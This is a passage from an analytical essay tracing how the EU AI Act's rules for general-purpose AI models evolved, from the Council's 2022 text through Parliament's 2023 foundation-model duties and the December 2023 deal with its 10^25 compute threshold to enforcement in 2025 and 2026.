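Other critics have built on the interview. Erixon repeats the charge in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, but he dates ChatGPT to early 2024, after the negotiators had reached their deal. He also thinks the Act's problems go well beyond general-purpose AI. Silicon Continent concedes that the high-risk categories it objects to predate the rush.

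Nick Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs, made the most recent version of this charge at a conference in September 2026. He said lawmakers had retrofitted the bill when they should have paused to ask whether they needed a different law, and he called the result "a dog's dinner" (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). Clegg said he had warned members of the European Parliament (MEPs) at the time. Meta was then lobbying on the same rules. During the trilogue, it sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles, according to *Byte by byte*, a 2023 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

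Uuk replied to the critics in July 2026. He argues that ChatGPT made the gap "politically impossible to ignore" rather than revealing it, and that the institutions were right to revise the law when the technology changed. He accepts that the resulting urgency shaped Parliament's rules. He and Mazzini agree on much of what happened in 2023 but disagree about whether it was a failure.

Uuk has an interest too, since he helped to shape these rules and his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, lobbied for them. The institute had warned of the gap early. In March 2023 it also published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Silicon Continent counts that letter among the sources of the pressure to rush.

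### Parliament before and after ChatGPT

Parliament's record supports the critics better than the Council's does. Parliament's two lead negotiators, Benifei and Tudorache, published their first text, the *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*, on 20 April 2022. It did not exempt any type of AI in advance, including general-purpose AI, although PYMNTS reported that some MEPs wanted such an exemption. Agence Europe quotes Tudorache as rejecting the Council's idea of excluding some kinds of AI, but then assuring suppliers of general-purpose systems that they "need not worry" about any regulatory burden. The draft would probably have imposed no duties on general-purpose AI until somebody chose a regulated use, which is close to what Slovenia had proposed. The French presidency went much further in Articles 4a to 4c, which it circulated about three weeks after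 the draft report.

By June 2022, MEPs in the lead committees had tabled more than 3,300 amendments, according to Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022). That figure covers the whole Act, so it shows little about general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that Parliament debated general-purpose AI heavily from that summer, but the debate settled little. In February 2023, more than two months after ChatGPT's release, Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. In the Reuters article *Behind EU lawmakers’ challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, Coulter and Mukherjee contrast this remark with the speed of events over the next two months.

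In March, the two negotiators proposed to classify as high-risk any system that could produce complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 meetings on AI between MEPs and outside groups that month, the most of any month in its 2023 data. Parliament then dropped the idea and turned to separate duties for foundation models.

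The MEPs agreed on a draft in 11 days, from 17 to 27 April. Benifei and Tudorache proposed that companies with generative AI should disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. The group rejected a stricter plan from Voss that would have required companies to get permission to use that material. Tudorache was "positively surprised" at how easily they had agreed.

Coulter and Mukherjee's sources were four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks, so there is little reason to doubt their figure of 11 days. But those days were the last stage of the work. Parliament had been discussing general-purpose AI for months, and the high-risk proposal of March was a first attempt at the same problem. The copyright duty seems to be the part that MEPs both devised and agreed on in those 11 days.

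Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Article 28b of that position required developers of foundation models to work with independent experts to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, and to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models also had to disclose that their output came from AI, design the model so that it would not produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted training data. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the final deal, treats Parliament's slowness as an advantage because it gave MEPs time to consider new developments. This is reasonable, since Parliament would probably have adopted a position without Article 28b if it had kept to the Council's timetable.

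The article also changed the basis for regulation. The Council had placed duties on a developer because customers might use its system for something high-risk. Parliament placed duties on the developer of any foundation model, however customers used it, and wrote them into the law without waiting for the Commission to adapt them.

### The autumn of 2023

The trilogue opened on the evening of Parliament's vote, but the negotiators left foundation models until late. Spain held the Council presidency by then. On 17 October it sent Coreper a note, published by the Council of the EU, that described possible compromises but proposed no legal wording. Under these compromises, all developers of foundation models would document and evaluate their models and inform the firms that build on them. Developers of "very capable" models would also have to assess systemic risks and let approved outsiders attack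 their models to find weaknesses. A new AI Office inside the Commission would enforce the rules.

A model would count as very capable if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The presidency did not give a number, but it suggested using the amount expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025. It admitted that this measure came from "very recent research" on language models alone, and that knowledge of the risks was still developing.

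TVBS News links the idea of systemic risk to the open letter and to President Biden's executive order on AI. The letter may well have contributed, but the idea cannot have come from the order, because Biden signed it on 30 October, thirteen days after the date of the presidency's note.

France then objected that Parliament's duties were too strict. It had hopes for Mistral AI, a French developer founded that May, which had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, wrote that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Germany and Italy joined the opposition, and in November the three governments jointly proposed that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. This was a change of position for France, whose presidency had written the first duties for developers in May 2022. But a presidency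 drafts on behalf of all the member states, and Mistral did not exist at the time.

On 28 November the presidency gave the ambassadors a full legal draft, in a second note from the Council of the EU. It described the duties as "very limited" and let developers show compliance through codes of practice, which brought it closer to the three governments' position. It replaced foundation models with general-purpose AI models and set the threshold for systemic risk at 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) used in training. Biden's order used the same figure, as did a prominent research paper of July 2023.

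The November draft still contained much of the Council's old Article 4b. Under a provisional Article Z, general-purpose systems that people could use directly for a high-risk purpose had to meet the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt through implementing acts within 18 months. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December had no such article. It also lowered the threshold to 10^25 and required model evaluation only from developers of models with systemic risk, while the November draft had required it from all developers. The negotiators announced a deal on 8 December.

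The threshold therefore fell by a factor of ten in eight days, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that figures as low as 10^21 had been under discussion. By OpenAI's own estimate, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, which is well below both the November and December figures but far above 10^21. Ho Chih-hsing, a legal scholar in Taiwan quoted by TVBS News, asks what justifies a threshold that covers GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5. The December draft partly addressed such doubts by letting the AI Office designate models below the threshold and letting developers above it argue that their models posed no systemic risk.

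The rules for models were not obviously rushed. They took almost eight months, from the MEPs' drafting in April 2023 to the deal, compared with about six months between the French articles of May 2022 and the ambassadors' agreement on the Council's text. The systemic-risk tier took only 52 days from the October note to the deal. The negotiators borrowed the two-tier structure from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which places extra duties on the largest ones. Companies also had plenty of chances to object. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry. Still, 52 days is a short time to invent a legal category, especially one based on research that the presidency itself called very recent.

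The three governments did not block the deal. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) notes that fears of a block lasted until the ambassadors approved the final text on 2 February 2024.

### The Council's 2022 text and the final Act

Only part of the Council's work survived. The table compares the text the ambassadors accepted in November 2022 with the Act as it became law.

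| Element | Council text, 2022 | Final Act | Status | First appearance in a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the rules | General-purpose AI systems | General-purpose AI models | Changed | Spring 2023, as foundation models |
| Who has duties | Developers of systems with possible high-risk uses | Every provider of a model | Changed | Spring 2023 |
| Exemption for excluding high-risk uses | Yes | No, for models | Dropped | May 2022 |
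| Technical documentation | Yes, after the implementing acts | Yes, with its own list of contents | Carried over, with changes | May 2022 |
| Information for firms that build on the product | Yes, if they build high-risk systems | Yes, for all of them | Carried over and widened | May 2022 |
| Public summary of training content | No | Yes | New | April 2023 |
| Policy on copyright | No | Yes | New | October 2023 |
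| Detailed rules | Implementing acts within 18 months | Codes of practice, with implementing acts in reserve | Changed | October 2023, as codes of conduct |
| Enforcement | National authorities | The Commission, through the AI Office | Changed | October 2023 |
| Extra duties for systemic risk | No | Yes | New | October 2023 |
| Training-compute threshold | No | 10^25 operations | New | October 2023 without a figure; 6 December 2023 at 10^25 |
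| Open-source developers | Same duties as others | Fewer duties, unless the model has systemic risk | Changed | November 2023, as a question to governments |

The two duties that carried over, documentation and information for other firms, come from the French draft. Under Article 25 of the final Act, a firm that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This is roughly what Slovenia proposed in November 2021, before the French draft.

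In his slides, Mazzini criticises the rules for general-purpose AI as vague, with essential details left to codes of practice. That description is fair, but ChatGPT did not cause all the vagueness. The Council's 2022 text left more open, because almost none of its duties would have applied until the Commission had adapted them. The final Act at least sets out the duties and leaves only how to meet them to the codes.

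The later rules are not always stricter, as the recruitment tool shows. Suppose again that a language model ranks women lower for engineering jobs because of its training data. Under the Council's text, the developer would eventually have had to examine that data for bias in some form. Under the final Act, the developer of an ordinary model has to describe its data and its methods for detecting bias, and give the recruitment company enough information to understand the model's limits, but does not have to correct the fault. If the model is above the threshold, its developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The December draft mentions harmful bias among these risks, but only bias serious enough to affect communities or society would clearly qualify.

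However, the developer can no longer avoid its duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. It has duties even if nobody uses the model for recruitment, and developers of the most capable models must test them for dangers unrelated to Annex III's list of high-risk uses, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Council's 2022 text could not cover those dangers because its duties depended on that list.

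### The rules today

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission published the code of practice three weeks earlier, after nearly a thousand participants had worked on it. Uuk reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among its more than twenty signatories. Meta declined to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

For the first year the Commission could not enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order companies to withdraw them from the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in July 2026, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes growing doubts in October about whether regulators have the resources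 to enforce the Act.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, apparently without changing the substance of these rules. The duties Uuk lists in July 2026, both for ordinary models and for those with systemic risk, match those on Mazzini's slides from August 2025.
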